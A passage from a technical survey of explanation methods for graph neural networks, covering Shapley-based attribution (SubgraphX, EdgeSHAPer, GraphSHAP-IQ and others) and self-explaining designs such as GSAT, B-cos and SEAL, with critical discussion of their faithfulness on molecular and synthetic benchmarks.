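The Möbius terms in each column add up to the output, which is 1. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the members of its group. Under OR, *a* therefore gets ½, which is its own term of 1 plus half of the pair's term of −1.

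Signs are harder to interpret for larger groups. If a molecule has three halogen atoms and any one of them is enough for the prediction, each atom has a term of +1, each pair −1 and the trio +1. The trio's term is also +1 if the network requires all three atoms, so a positive three-way term is not evidence of cooperation unless one also checks the pairs. Users usually stop at pairs, because a molecule with 30 atoms has about a billion groups.

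### Sampling the coalitions

Exact Shapley values are just as expensive, because every coalition needs its own prediction. Most methods therefore evaluate a sample.

SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced, looks for the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value. It treats the whole subgraph as one player and each remaining node as another. To find good candidates it uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the full graph, and each branch removes one node, keeping the largest piece if the graph falls apart. At each step the search takes the branch with the highest value of

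$$Q + \lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{visits to all branches}}}{1 + \text{visits to this branch}},$$

where $R$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph that the branch leads to and $Q$ is the average score of earlier searches through it. The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried. After 20 searches, the method returns the best subgraph of the allowed size.

To make the scoring feasible, SubgraphX samples 100 coalitions per subgraph, and for a network with *L* layers it draws them only from nodes within *L* hops of the subgraph. The hop limit is an approximation because it can exclude nodes that interact with the subgraph. In a one-layer network, for example, the two end atoms of a three-atom chain are two bonds apart, but both send messages to the middle atom, where they can interact.

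On 50 molecules with 25 atoms on average, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. Removing SubgraphX's explanations lowered the network's output by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's. Evaluating every coalition took more than ten hours. Sampling from all nodes instead of nearby ones took 865 seconds, about eleven times as long as SubgraphX, probably mostly because that run also drew ten times as many samples. Yuan and colleagues present the difference as the benefit of restricting sampling to nearby nodes. Like other explanation subgraphs, SubgraphX's result {*a*, *b*} can't distinguish the AND network from the OR network.

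EdgeSHAPer scores bonds instead of atoms, estimating each bond's Shapley value from randomly generated graphs. *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2022) reports that 100 samples per bond are enough for a good approximation. Each sample requires two predictions, one with the bond and one without, so a molecule with 25 bonds needs about 5,000 predictions, which take 1 to 1.5 minutes on a laptop. The scores vary slightly with the random seed. By default, the random graphs include each edge with a probability equal to the density of the original graph. For a molecule with 25 atoms and 25 bonds, that probability is 8%, so a random graph contains about two bonds and looks very little like a molecule.

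EdgeSHAPer gives each bond a positive or negative score, so a chemist can see which bonds lower a prediction. It needs only the network's outputs. For this reason, *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* used it on networks that merge atoms into larger nodes, where integrated gradients does not apply. Other researchers have used it on models of protein–ligand binding.

EdgeSHAPer draws new samples for every bond, which becomes too slow on large graphs. GNNShap, from Akkas (2024), in *GNNShap*, uses one set of samples for all edges. It explains predictions for single nodes and works in four steps:

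1. It discards edges whose messages cannot reach the node. On the citation graph Cora, this removes 78 edges per node on average.
2. It samples coalitions of every size, with more from the very small and very large sizes.
3. It runs the network on many coalitions at once on a graphics processor.
4. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which edges are present. The coefficient of each edge estimates its Shapley value.

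An earlier method, GraphSVX, sampled mainly very small and very large coalitions. Akkas ran this scheme and the new one in the same software. On Cora, removing the ten highest-scoring edges changed the predicted probability by 0.206 under the new scheme and 0.200 under the old. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% of edges changed it by 0.009 under the new scheme and 0.062 under the old. Medium-sized coalitions therefore help mainly to identify the edges that don't matter.

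With 10,000 samples, GNNShap explained 100 nodes in 4 to 46 seconds, depending on the graph, while GraphSVX took 260 to 4,057 seconds. The largest case had 10,530 edges, and 10,000 samples are too few to determine one coefficient per edge, so its scores are not reliable estimates of Shapley values. GNNShap has no guarantee of accuracy even on smaller graphs, and its tests used citation, co-author and web graphs, not molecules.

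### Exact values from the network's structure

GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, avoids sampling by identifying which interactions must be zero. In a network with *L* layers, an atom's final vector depends only on atoms within *L* bonds of it. If the readout is linear, for example a sum followed by a single linear layer, combining these vectors creates no new interactions, so a group of atoms can interact only if the whole group lies within *L* bonds of some atom. GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network only on coalitions that fit into such a neighborhood and calculates all Möbius interactions and Shapley values from the results.

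For methanol and a one-layer network, the carbon's neighborhood has five atoms and the oxygen's has three. They share two atoms, so there are 32 + 8 − 4 = 36 coalitions to evaluate instead of 64. With two layers, the carbon's neighborhood covers the whole molecule, so all 64 must be evaluated. The savings are much greater for larger molecules. One mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms needed 7,693 predictions instead of a billion. For many graphs with more than 100 nodes, fewer than 100,000 predictions were enough if the network had one or two layers. The savings shrink quickly as layers are added. On the Mutagenicity dataset, the number of predictions fell by a factor of about 100,000 with one layer but only about 100 with three. For deep networks or dense graphs, the method has to ignore interactions above a chosen size, which makes its results approximate.

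The requirement of a linear readout excludes some models, such as the textbook chapter's solubility model. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a GCN with a two-layer readout, they found interactions between atoms that share no neighborhood, although the scores for single atoms and pairs were similar to those with a linear readout.

Interactions can show more than atom scores can. In a molecule containing benzene, the largest positive Möbius interaction was among exactly the six ring atoms. In the mutagenic molecule, interactions along the nitro groups' bonds contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone, which suggests that the network responded to the group and not just to nitrogen.

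Another way to get exact values is to have fewer players. Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, splits each molecule at bonds that chemists could plausibly form in a synthesis. Most drug-like molecules yield fewer than ten fragments, and ten fragments have only 1,024 coalitions. Roth excluded molecules in the mutagenicity data with more than 16 fragments, which still allows up to 65,536 coalitions per molecule. The method works for any readout and any depth, but it cannot show which atom within a fragment matters.

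### Exact scores from a polynomial network

Integrated gradients also shares out credit. Its scores, known in game theory as Aumann–Shapley values, treat each feature as something that can be added gradually instead of all at once. Software usually has to approximate the integral, which introduces error. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) removed this error by changing the network.

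Their PolyGIN is a GIN that replaces max(0, *z*) with

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2,$$

where θ is trained, and replaces normalization with multiplication by trained constants. Everything else in a layer is linear, so each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial that relates the output to the input. After *L* layers the degree is at most $2^L$, and the gradient along the path from the reference to the input has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule for choosing and weighting points, integrates such a polynomial exactly with $2^{L-1}$ points. The four-layer networks in the experiments needed eight.

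Both three-atom rules can be written in this form. With *s* = *a* + *b*, the polynomial (*s*² − *s*)/2 matches AND and (3*s* − *s*²)/2 matches OR whenever *a* and *b* are 0 or 1. One layer needs the gradient at only one point, halfway along the path, where *s* = 1. Both polynomials have slope ½ there, so this single gradient gives each atom its exact score of ½ under either rule.

PolyGIN lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four datasets and gained slightly on the fifth, although on three of them it trained for two to eight times as many passes through the data:

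| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | GIN passes | PolyGIN passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.9% | 89.9% | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibitors) | 83.6% | 84.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 (text) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.8% | 81.0% | 100 | 800 |

The restriction rules out max(0, *z*) units, attention and batch normalization, so the method can't help a chemist who wants to explain an existing network. The guarantee covers the class score before the softmax, not the probability. Depth is also a problem, because ten layers would need 512 points and repeated squaring can make the numbers inside the network very large. Feng and colleagues report better sufficiency and necessity than five other explainers, including integrated gradients with 50 points. It is unclear how much of the improvement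 comes from exactness, since integrated gradients with 50 points should already give nearly the same scores on the same network.

### Removing groups of edges together

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) also proposes a way to account for joint effects with less computation. Its method, SeeExplainer, removes whole groups of edges at once, because some edges, such as the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group, can have a far larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

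The method first divides the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes. It then splits a group in two whenever the edge-to-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole group. Finally, it removes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how far the output falls. The explanation consists of the groups and edges whose removal has a larger effect than removing a single edge has on average. The grouping takes time proportional to (*m* + *n*) log *n* for *n* nodes and *m* edges, so the method can handle proteins with hundreds of nodes.

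SeeExplainer had the best combined score for necessity and sufficiency on all ten datasets, for both a GIN and a GCN. On Mutagenicity with a GIN it scored 78.6, and the next best method 55.6. There are good reasons to doubt that synergy explains this:

- The threshold does not test for synergy. Five edges that each lower the output by 0.1, independently of one another, lower it by 0.5 together and easily exceed the average for one edge.
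- The groups depend only on the shape of the graph, not on the network. A benzene ring as one group has a ratio of 6/6 = 1, while two halves of three atoms have ⅔ each, so the rule cuts the ring in half.
- The comparison may have favored larger explanations. The other methods had to shrink theirs to between half and a tenth of the graph, while SeeExplainer's scores were practically identical at every size setting, which suggests that its explanations did not shrink.

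The comparison also left out SubgraphX, which scores groups of nodes by their Shapley values. Chen and colleagues show that removing parts jointly takes little compute, but showing that the parts work together would require an interaction index.

### What the network receives when a part is absent

All of these methods need the GNN's output for a graph with missing parts. There is no blank atom, so each method needs a way to represent an absent part. SubgraphX sets the atom's features to zero and keeps its bonds, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. GraphSHAP-IQ uses the average features of the atoms in the graph, so an absent atom in methanol is represented as one-sixth carbon, two-thirds hydrogen and one-sixth oxygen. GNNShap removes edges and keeps all the atoms.

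The choice can matter more than the formula for sharing credit. In the three-atom chain with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the average value is ⅔, and the results are as follows:

| What happens to an absent part | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Atom gets the value 0 | ½ each, interaction +1 | ½ each, interaction −1 |
| Atom gets the average value ⅔ | ⅓ each, interaction 0 | 0 each, interaction 0 |
| Bond disappears, atoms stay | 1 for bond *a*–*b* | 0 for bond *a*–*b* |

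Every number in the table is an exact Shapley value or interaction index. When the average value is used as the replacement, the interaction that separated the two rules disappears, because replacing one atom by ⅔ no longer switches either network's unit on or off. If *c* were also 1, the average would be 1, and no atom would get any credit under either rule.

Roth deletes the atoms of absent fragments but lets the remaining atoms keep the features they had in the intact molecule. An atom that was bonded to a deleted fragment can therefore have a feature that records three neighbors when the graph contains only two. The empty molecule is a single node with all features at zero. To test how much this reference matters, Roth changed a random forest's output for the empty molecule from −1.06 to 0. The fragment scores before and after the change had a correlation of 0.98. But the change shifts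 the scores of all fragments in a molecule by the same amount, so it could not have altered their order. The test also did not change the inputs for partial molecules, where most of the uncertainty lies.

Another option is to score disconnected pieces separately. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches* does this with the Myerson value, a relative of the Shapley value in which parts can have a joint effect only if the graph connects them. If a coalition falls into two pieces, its payoff is the sum of their payoffs. This takes the molecule's structure into account, but each piece may still be unlike anything in the training data.

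Results on molecules with known answers suggest that a more exact calculation does not overcome this problem. The benchmark of Proszewska and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the atoms of the correct pattern above others, with 0.5 being chance. Plain sampling of Shapley values scored 0.83, SubgraphX 0.74 and GraphSHAP-IQ 0.72. EdgeSHAPer scored 0.58 on bonds. When the molecule contained no pattern, SubgraphX correctly singled out no atom in 94% of cases, GraphSHAP-IQ in 64% and plain sampling in 48%. Proszewska and colleagues had expected sampling methods to mark irrelevant atoms in such molecules, partly because masking atoms produces off-distribution graphs.

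Replacing a part of the graph with a real alternative tests the scores without running the network on an incomplete graph. Roth did this for a molecule that a GCN classed as mutagenic, in which one fragment scored 5.8 and another 0.6. When Roth replaced the first with fragments that usually lower the prediction, the network classed 92% of the new molecules as harmless. Replacing the second had that effect in only 19% of cases, so the scores ranked the two fragments correctly for this molecule.

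## Networks built to explain themselves

The explainers described so far take a trained network as given, and many of them have to run it on partial graphs unlike anything in its training data. A self-explaining network instead makes the explanation part of the prediction. In the most common design, an extractor *e* selects a subgraph and a classifier *g* predicts from that subgraph alone:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

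The extractor and the classifier train together, so the classifier's training data includes partial graphs. The classifier receives only the subgraph. The argument that this makes the explanation faithful by construction covers only the classifier, because the extractor still takes the whole graph as input.

### Dropping edges at random

A well-known network of this kind is GSAT (graph stochastic attention), from *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Its extractor runs message passing on the whole graph and computes a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each edge *i* from the final vectors of the edge's two nodes. During training, the edge stays in the graph with probability $p_i$ and disappears otherwise. The classifier has to predict the label from what remains, and the loss is

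$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_i \Big[\, p_i \log(p_i/r) + (1-p_i)\log\big((1-p_i)/(1-r)\big) \Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $G_S$ is the graph after the random dropping, β is the weight of the penalty and *r* is a fixed number, 0.7 by default. The bracket is zero at $p_i = r$ and grows as $p_i$ moves away from *r* in either direction, so an edge that the prediction doesn't depend on settles at 0.7. If losing an edge would spoil the prediction, the first term pushes its probability toward 1, where the penalty is β log(1/0.7), or about 0.36β. The edges with the highest probabilities form the explanation.

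Suppose the classifier follows one of the two three-atom rules, with *a* = *b* = 1 and the label 1. Under AND, dropping the edge *a*–*b* changes the output to 0, so the edge's probability has to rise to 1. Under OR, *a* alone is enough to give the output 1, so the probability of *a*–*b* stays at 0.7. The probability of *b*–*c* stays at 0.7 under both rules.

The penalty limits how much information about the graph reaches the classifier but sets no target for the size of the explanation. The paper argues that a size limit suits molecules badly, because the groups that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉. It also shows why training both parts together can help. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in their first 5 to 10 passes through the data and then got worse, although their loss kept falling, so a user without a known answer to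 check against could not tell when to stop training.

The table shows how well four methods ranked the edges of the expected pattern above other edges (100 is perfect, 50 is chance). The network was a GIN in each case. MNIST-75sp contains graphs made from images of handwritten digits. In Spurious-Motif, a planted motif determines the class, but in the training data the rest of the graph also predicts the class.

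| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 67.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 98.7 |
| MUTAG | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 99.6 |
| MNIST-75sp | 59.0 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 83.4 |
| Spurious-Motif, strongest shortcut | 58.9 | 72.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

GSAT predicted about as accurately as the plain GIN. It scored 76.5 on HIV inhibition, compared with the GIN's 76.7, and raised accuracy on the digits from 95.7% to 96.2%. Using $p_i$ as a fixed weight instead of a probability hurt more than any other change in the paper's ablations, so the randomness matters.

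The paper also offers a guarantee against shortcuts. If one subgraph determines the label, apart from independent noise, and the label in turn determines the subgraph, then that subgraph maximizes the objective from which GSAT's loss derives. The second condition rarely holds in chemistry, because a nitro group and a set of fused rings can each make a molecule mutagenic. GSAT's results on Spurious-Motif, a task with three classes, also fall far short of the guarantee, since with the strongest shortcut it raised accuracy only from 38.6% to 44.2%.

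### Adding noise to positions

Many scientific measurements are points in space, such as the hits that particles leave in a detector. Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, extended the idea to such data. Their method, LRI, joins each point to its nearest neighbors to form a graph and comes in two versions. LRI-Bernoulli drops whole points at random, much as GSAT drops edges, and so tests whether a point's presence matters. LRI-Gaussian keeps every point but shifts its position by random noise with a learned covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which tests whether its location matters:

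$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid \tilde G) + \beta \sum_v D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma I)\big)$$

$\tilde G$ is the graph with shifted points. The second term measures how much each point's noise differs from standard noise, which is equal in all directions and whose amount is set by σ. Points whose exact position matters end up with less noise. LRI-Gaussian has to find the nearest neighbors again after each shift, because the old edges would reveal the original positions.

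Miao and colleagues compared LRI with post-hoc methods on four tasks where they knew which points should matter. The table gives their results for DGCNN, one of the three networks they tested, on the same scale as the previous table.

| Task | Gradients of positions | Grad-CAM (adapted) | PGExplainer (adapted) | LRI-Bernoulli | LRI-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson decaying into two muons | 65.9 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
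| Tau particle decaying into three muons | 80.8 | 68.4 | 55.0 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Molecule with two chosen functional groups | 72.1 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| Protein binding a small molecule | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 51.8 |

With another network, EGNN, LRI-Gaussian did not lower the prediction score on any of the four tasks. On the protein task, all the methods ranked amino acids little better than chance overall. But 68% of LRI-Bernoulli's 20 highest-ranked amino acids belonged to the binding site, compared with 45% for a random choice.

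The shape of the learned noise also reflects two physical quantities that a score for each hit could not show, the particle's direction and the strength of the magnetic field. Moving a hit along a particle's track changes the prediction less than moving it sideways, so the noise stretches along the track. In a magnetic field of 2 tesla, the noise's long axis pointed within 5° of the particle's true direction on average, while gradients were off by 23° and a random guess would be off by 45°. The ratio of the noise's two axes followed the field's strength, up to a constant factor.

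### Comparing a graph with prototypes

*ProtGNN* (2021) instead classifies a graph by its resemblance to known examples. The network represents each graph as a vector and learns several vectors of the same kind, called prototypes, for each class. It measures how similar the input's vector is to each prototype, and a final layer weights these similarities to produce the class scores. A chemist could then read a prediction as "mutagenic, because the molecule resembles this fragment".

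A learned vector does not correspond to any fragment, so a training step called projection replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar subgraph in the training graphs of its class. There are too many subgraphs to check them all, so ProtGNN uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, and considers only small connected subgraphs.

The effect on accuracy depends on the dataset. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) reports 86.5% accuracy for ProtGNN and 87.3% for a GIN on Graph-SST2, a text dataset. In tests by Christiansen and colleagues, ProtGNN reached 85% on BBBP but only 51% on BA-2Motifs, which is no better than guessing between its two classes.

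Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful in terms of prototypes but not once they are translated into atoms. The class scores come from the similarities, but a similarity between two vectors doesn't show which atoms caused it. The prototypes may not describe their class well either. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, found that ProtGNN's top prototype for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG did not contain the nitro group. They also compared the effect of ignoring the most class-specific prototypes with that of using only those. The first effect should be much larger, but the difference was between +0.5 and −3.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but that doesn't explain why the difference was so close to zero.

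### A linear map for each input

Two other designs have no extractor and make the output an exact sum of contributions. The B-cos GNN of Groß and colleagues replaces the ordinary layers inside a GIN with a transform that has no constants:

$$\mathrm{out}_j = |\cos(x, \hat w_j)|^{B-1}\; \hat w_j^\top x$$

The trained weight vector $\hat w_j$ has length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in its direction. At *B* = 1 the transform is linear. At *B* = 2, the setting Groß and colleagues recommend, the output is large only if the input closely matches the weights. For any given input, each layer multiplies by a matrix, so the whole network does too:

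$$\hat y = W(X, A)\, x$$

Here *x* lists the features of all the atoms. Multiplying each feature by its entry in *W* gives contributions that add up exactly to the output. The contributions also add up exactly in a network of max(0, *x*) units without added constants, but B-cos training pushes the weights to align with the patterns the network responds to.

Even when the atoms' contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't predict the effect of removing an atom, because *W* changes with the input. For example, a B-cos unit with *B* = 2 and equal weights on two atoms outputs √2 ≈ 1.41 when both atoms are set to 1, and each atom contributes half. Setting one atom to 0 reduces the output to 0.5, a loss of 65%.

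Groß and colleagues report the following F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dihalobenzene isomers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| NCI1 (activity against lung cancer cells) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (HIV inhibition) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-75sp (digits) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The B-cos network lost 6 to 8 points on the two datasets with real assay results. It gained on the digits, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper lists the GIN at 0.86 in one place and about 0.90 in another.

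B-cos explanations matched the expected patterns better than those from three other methods. In the isomer task, the network has to identify which halogen a benzene ring carries and where the two halogen atoms sit, so the correct explanation consists of eight atoms, the six in the ring and both halogens. The overlap with these atoms was 0.96 for B-cos (1 is perfect), 0.83 for integrated gradients, 0.48 for GSAT and 0.36 for GNNExplainer. B-cos took about one millisecond per explanation, compared with 316 for GNNExplainer. GSAT did worse than in its own paper, and Groß and colleagues say they could not reproduce its published accuracy on all datasets with their networks.

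The design requires layers that sum the vectors of each node's neighbors, which excludes averaging and attention. Groß and colleagues consider it suitable for classification and leave regression to future work, including the prediction of properties such as energies and solubilities. The design assigns contributions to atoms and their features, but not to bonds.

### Adding up fragments

Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, use larger units. Their network, SEAL, divides a molecule into fragments with chemical rules, adds up the final atom vectors $h_v$ in each fragment $F_i$ and converts each sum into one number:

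$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\sum_{v \in F_i} h_v\Big), \qquad \hat y = b + \sum_i c_i$$

The constant *b* is trained, and the formula leaves out a normalization step. The difficulty is that an atom's final vector contains information from neighboring fragments. SEAL therefore has separate weights for messages within a fragment and messages between fragments, and its loss penalizes the second kind:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\lVert W^{(l)}_{\text{inter}} \big\rVert_1$$

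If λ is large enough to eliminate the messages between fragments, removing a fragment changes the output by exactly $c_i$, which is also the fragment's Shapley value. But such a network can't learn a rule like "toxic if exactly one of these two groups is present", because each fragment contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present. Musiał and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not significantly reduce accuracy.

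They tested SEAL on the benchmark of Proszewska and colleagues. The second and third columns below show how well each network separated the two classes, and the next two show how well the explanations ranked the correct atoms. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. "Best post-hoc" is the best of six explainers applied to the GIN.

| Task | GIN | SEAL | Best post-hoc explanation | SEAL explanation | λ |
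|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Halogen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Indole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |
| PAINS | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0 |

SEAL had a clear advantage on ring counting and indole. For boron, the rules often leave the atom inside a larger fragment, and SEAL can't single out one atom of a fragment. The large-ring result is more worrying because the network's predictions were almost always right, but its explanations ranked the correct atoms worse than chance. Musiał and colleagues point to large fragments and the small number of positive examples. On the PAINS task λ is 0, so nothing discourages fragments from exchanging information, and a fragment's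 contribution may partly reflect its neighbors.

On measured properties, SEAL roughly matched a GIN at predicting whether a molecule blocks hERG, a heart ion channel (0.85 against the GIN's 0.86). It did worse than the GIN at predicting inhibition of the liver enzyme CYP2C9 (0.81 against 0.86) and solubility (a mean error of 0.47 against 0.41). Musiał and colleagues asked chemists which of nine explanations best marked the atoms that make a compound soluble, and SEAL's explanation received the most votes for 14 of 19 compounds. The votes are evidence of plausibility, since the chemists judged the pictures without testing the network.

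### What the loss rewards

Explanations from self-explaining networks proved less faithful than promised when Christiansen and colleagues compared them with random subgraphs of the same size. One network, GISST, penalizes the size of its explanations. On BBBP, keeping only GISST's explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for 29% of molecules, while keeping only a random subgraph did so for 21%. On BA-2Motifs, removing the explanation from PIGNN, a prototype network, changed whether the prediction was correct for 1% of graphs, while removing a random subgraph did so for 50%. Other results were better, such as PIGNN's on BBBP, where keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for 7% of molecules, compared with 20% for a random subgraph.

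*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble. It assumes a perfectly accurate network whose extractor either fully selects an edge or doesn't select it. The losses of GISST, GSAT and LRI then reach their minimum exactly when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph that still gets the right class. The paper calls these subgraphs trivial explanations and proves that they have two defects:

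- **They can be ambiguous.** Different rules, such as "the graph has an edge" and "no node is isolated", can share all their trivial explanations, so even collecting explanations from a whole dataset doesn't reveal which rule the network follows.
- **They can be unfaithful.** Under the first rule, a single edge is a trivial explanation, but its necessity is zero if the graph has other edges.

Trivial explanations are a good target when the rule is that a graph contains a certain motif, such as a chemical group that is toxic on its own. The smallest sufficient subgraph is then the motif itself, and adding back any other part of the graph can't change the prediction. This holds only for graphs that contain the motif, so it does not help explain why a molecule is harmless.

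Training these networks to give more faithful explanations would create other problems. If the task is to detect whether a graph has an edge, the explanation with the best faithfulness score is the whole graph. In general, finding the explanation with the best score requires checking the network's output on every subgraph, which is rarely feasible.

To avoid expressing every rule as a subgraph, the paper proposes a dual-channel GNN. It runs a self-explaining network alongside a simple linear model of the summed node features, and a small logic network combines the two outputs. In one test, the label depended on whether a graph had more red or blue nodes. The dual-channel network used only the linear model, whose weights showed the rule directly. In another test, positive graphs had at least two red nodes and a cycle. The network used both channels, and removing either one reduced accuracy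 from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

The dual-channel version also did better on most graphs unlike the training data. In the harder of two tests on red-and-blue graphs that were larger or had a different structure, the accuracy of SMGNN, a self-explaining network, rose from 85% to 100%, but on one motif task it fell from 62% to 43%. On MUTAG and BBBP, the combined network relied almost entirely on the subgraph channel, so a chemist would gain little from the dual-channel design on those datasets. The subgraph channel still consists of an extractor and a classifier, with the same weaknesses.

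### Labels encoded in irrelevant nodes

The formal result above assumes that the classifier would also be right if it saw the whole graph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, drop this assumption and find a more serious failure. Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes that belong to class 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which therefore carry no information about the class. Now consider this network:

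$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if } \#\text{red} \ge \#\text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if } \#\text{blue} > \#\text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \end{cases}$$

For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the extractor counts the colors and selects the violet node, and the classifier outputs 1. The network is right every time, and the classifier receives only the violet node. Yet the prediction depends entirely on the red and blue nodes, which never appear in an explanation. The extractor has classified the graph itself and uses its choice of node to pass the answer to the classifier.

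The theorem by Azzolin and colleagues generalizes this example. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections, and that every graph contains an "anchor set", a set of nodes with one for each class. Under these assumptions, an extractor can encode the label in the anchor nodes while the network reaches the lowest possible loss. The result covers GSAT, LRI, SMGNN and two other designs. The choice of code is also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet in both parts gives an equally good network with reversed explanations.

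Penalties on the explanation don't prevent this and can even encourage it, because selecting a single violet node incurs a smaller penalty than selecting the eight nodes that determine the class. GSAT's guarantee doesn't exclude it either. The proof shows only that the true subgraph is one of the best choices, and the code does equally well when the label and the true subgraph determine each other exactly. Nearly every organic molecule contains both carbon and hydrogen, so an extractor could use a similar code for molecules, selecting a carbon atom for "mutagenic" and a hydrogen atom for "harmless".

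The theorem shows that such networks can exist, but not that training produces them, so Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their normal losses and examined the explanations. DIR, the third design, keeps a fixed share of the graph. The sentences in the last three rows each had one added comma and one added period.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations mark |
|---|---|---|---|
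| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background pixels |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | Single atoms weakly related to the class |
| Sentences, by sentiment | DIR, keeping 10% | 82.5% | Punctuation and common function words |
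| Sentences, by sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |
| Sentences, by sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole sentence |

The failure can therefore arise without anyone intending it, but it doesn't always occur, and the same design can fail on one dataset and work on another. The experiments don't show how common it is in practice, because Azzolin and colleagues tuned the networks toward short explanations. For DIR, they kept 1% of the graph instead of the original 50%. The MUTAG result is the most relevant to chemistry but also the least clear, because a weakly informative atom could be a code or just a poor explanation. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, and several common faithfulness scores often fail to detect it, so Azzolin and colleagues propose a new score named EST. Someone who controls the training can also produce such explanations deliberately to hide what a network relies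 on.

B-cos networks and SEAL have no extractor that could pass on a code, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but related errors are still possible. In SEAL, a fragment's contribution can reflect a neighboring fragment if messages pass between them. In a B-cos network, the weight on a violet node can depend on the other nodes, so its contribution can vary with the class even when the node is the same in every graph.

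### Explaining the explanation again

Edge scores often change when a network is rerun on its own explanation, because they depend on each edge's surroundings. Tai and colleagues propose that only some edges are affected because training gives the others a stable signal, either for or against. If so, the unstable scores should mostly belong to edges the network doesn't need.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changes. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores in the first and second runs, the corrected score is

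$$\tilde m = \max\Big(0,\; \big(1 - \eta\,\lvert m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\rvert\big)\, m^{(1)}\Big).$$

With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.36, so it now ranks below an edge that scored 0.7 both times. To choose η, Tai and colleagues briefly retrain the classifier on the corrected explanations and pick a value that gives high accuracy on held-out graphs.

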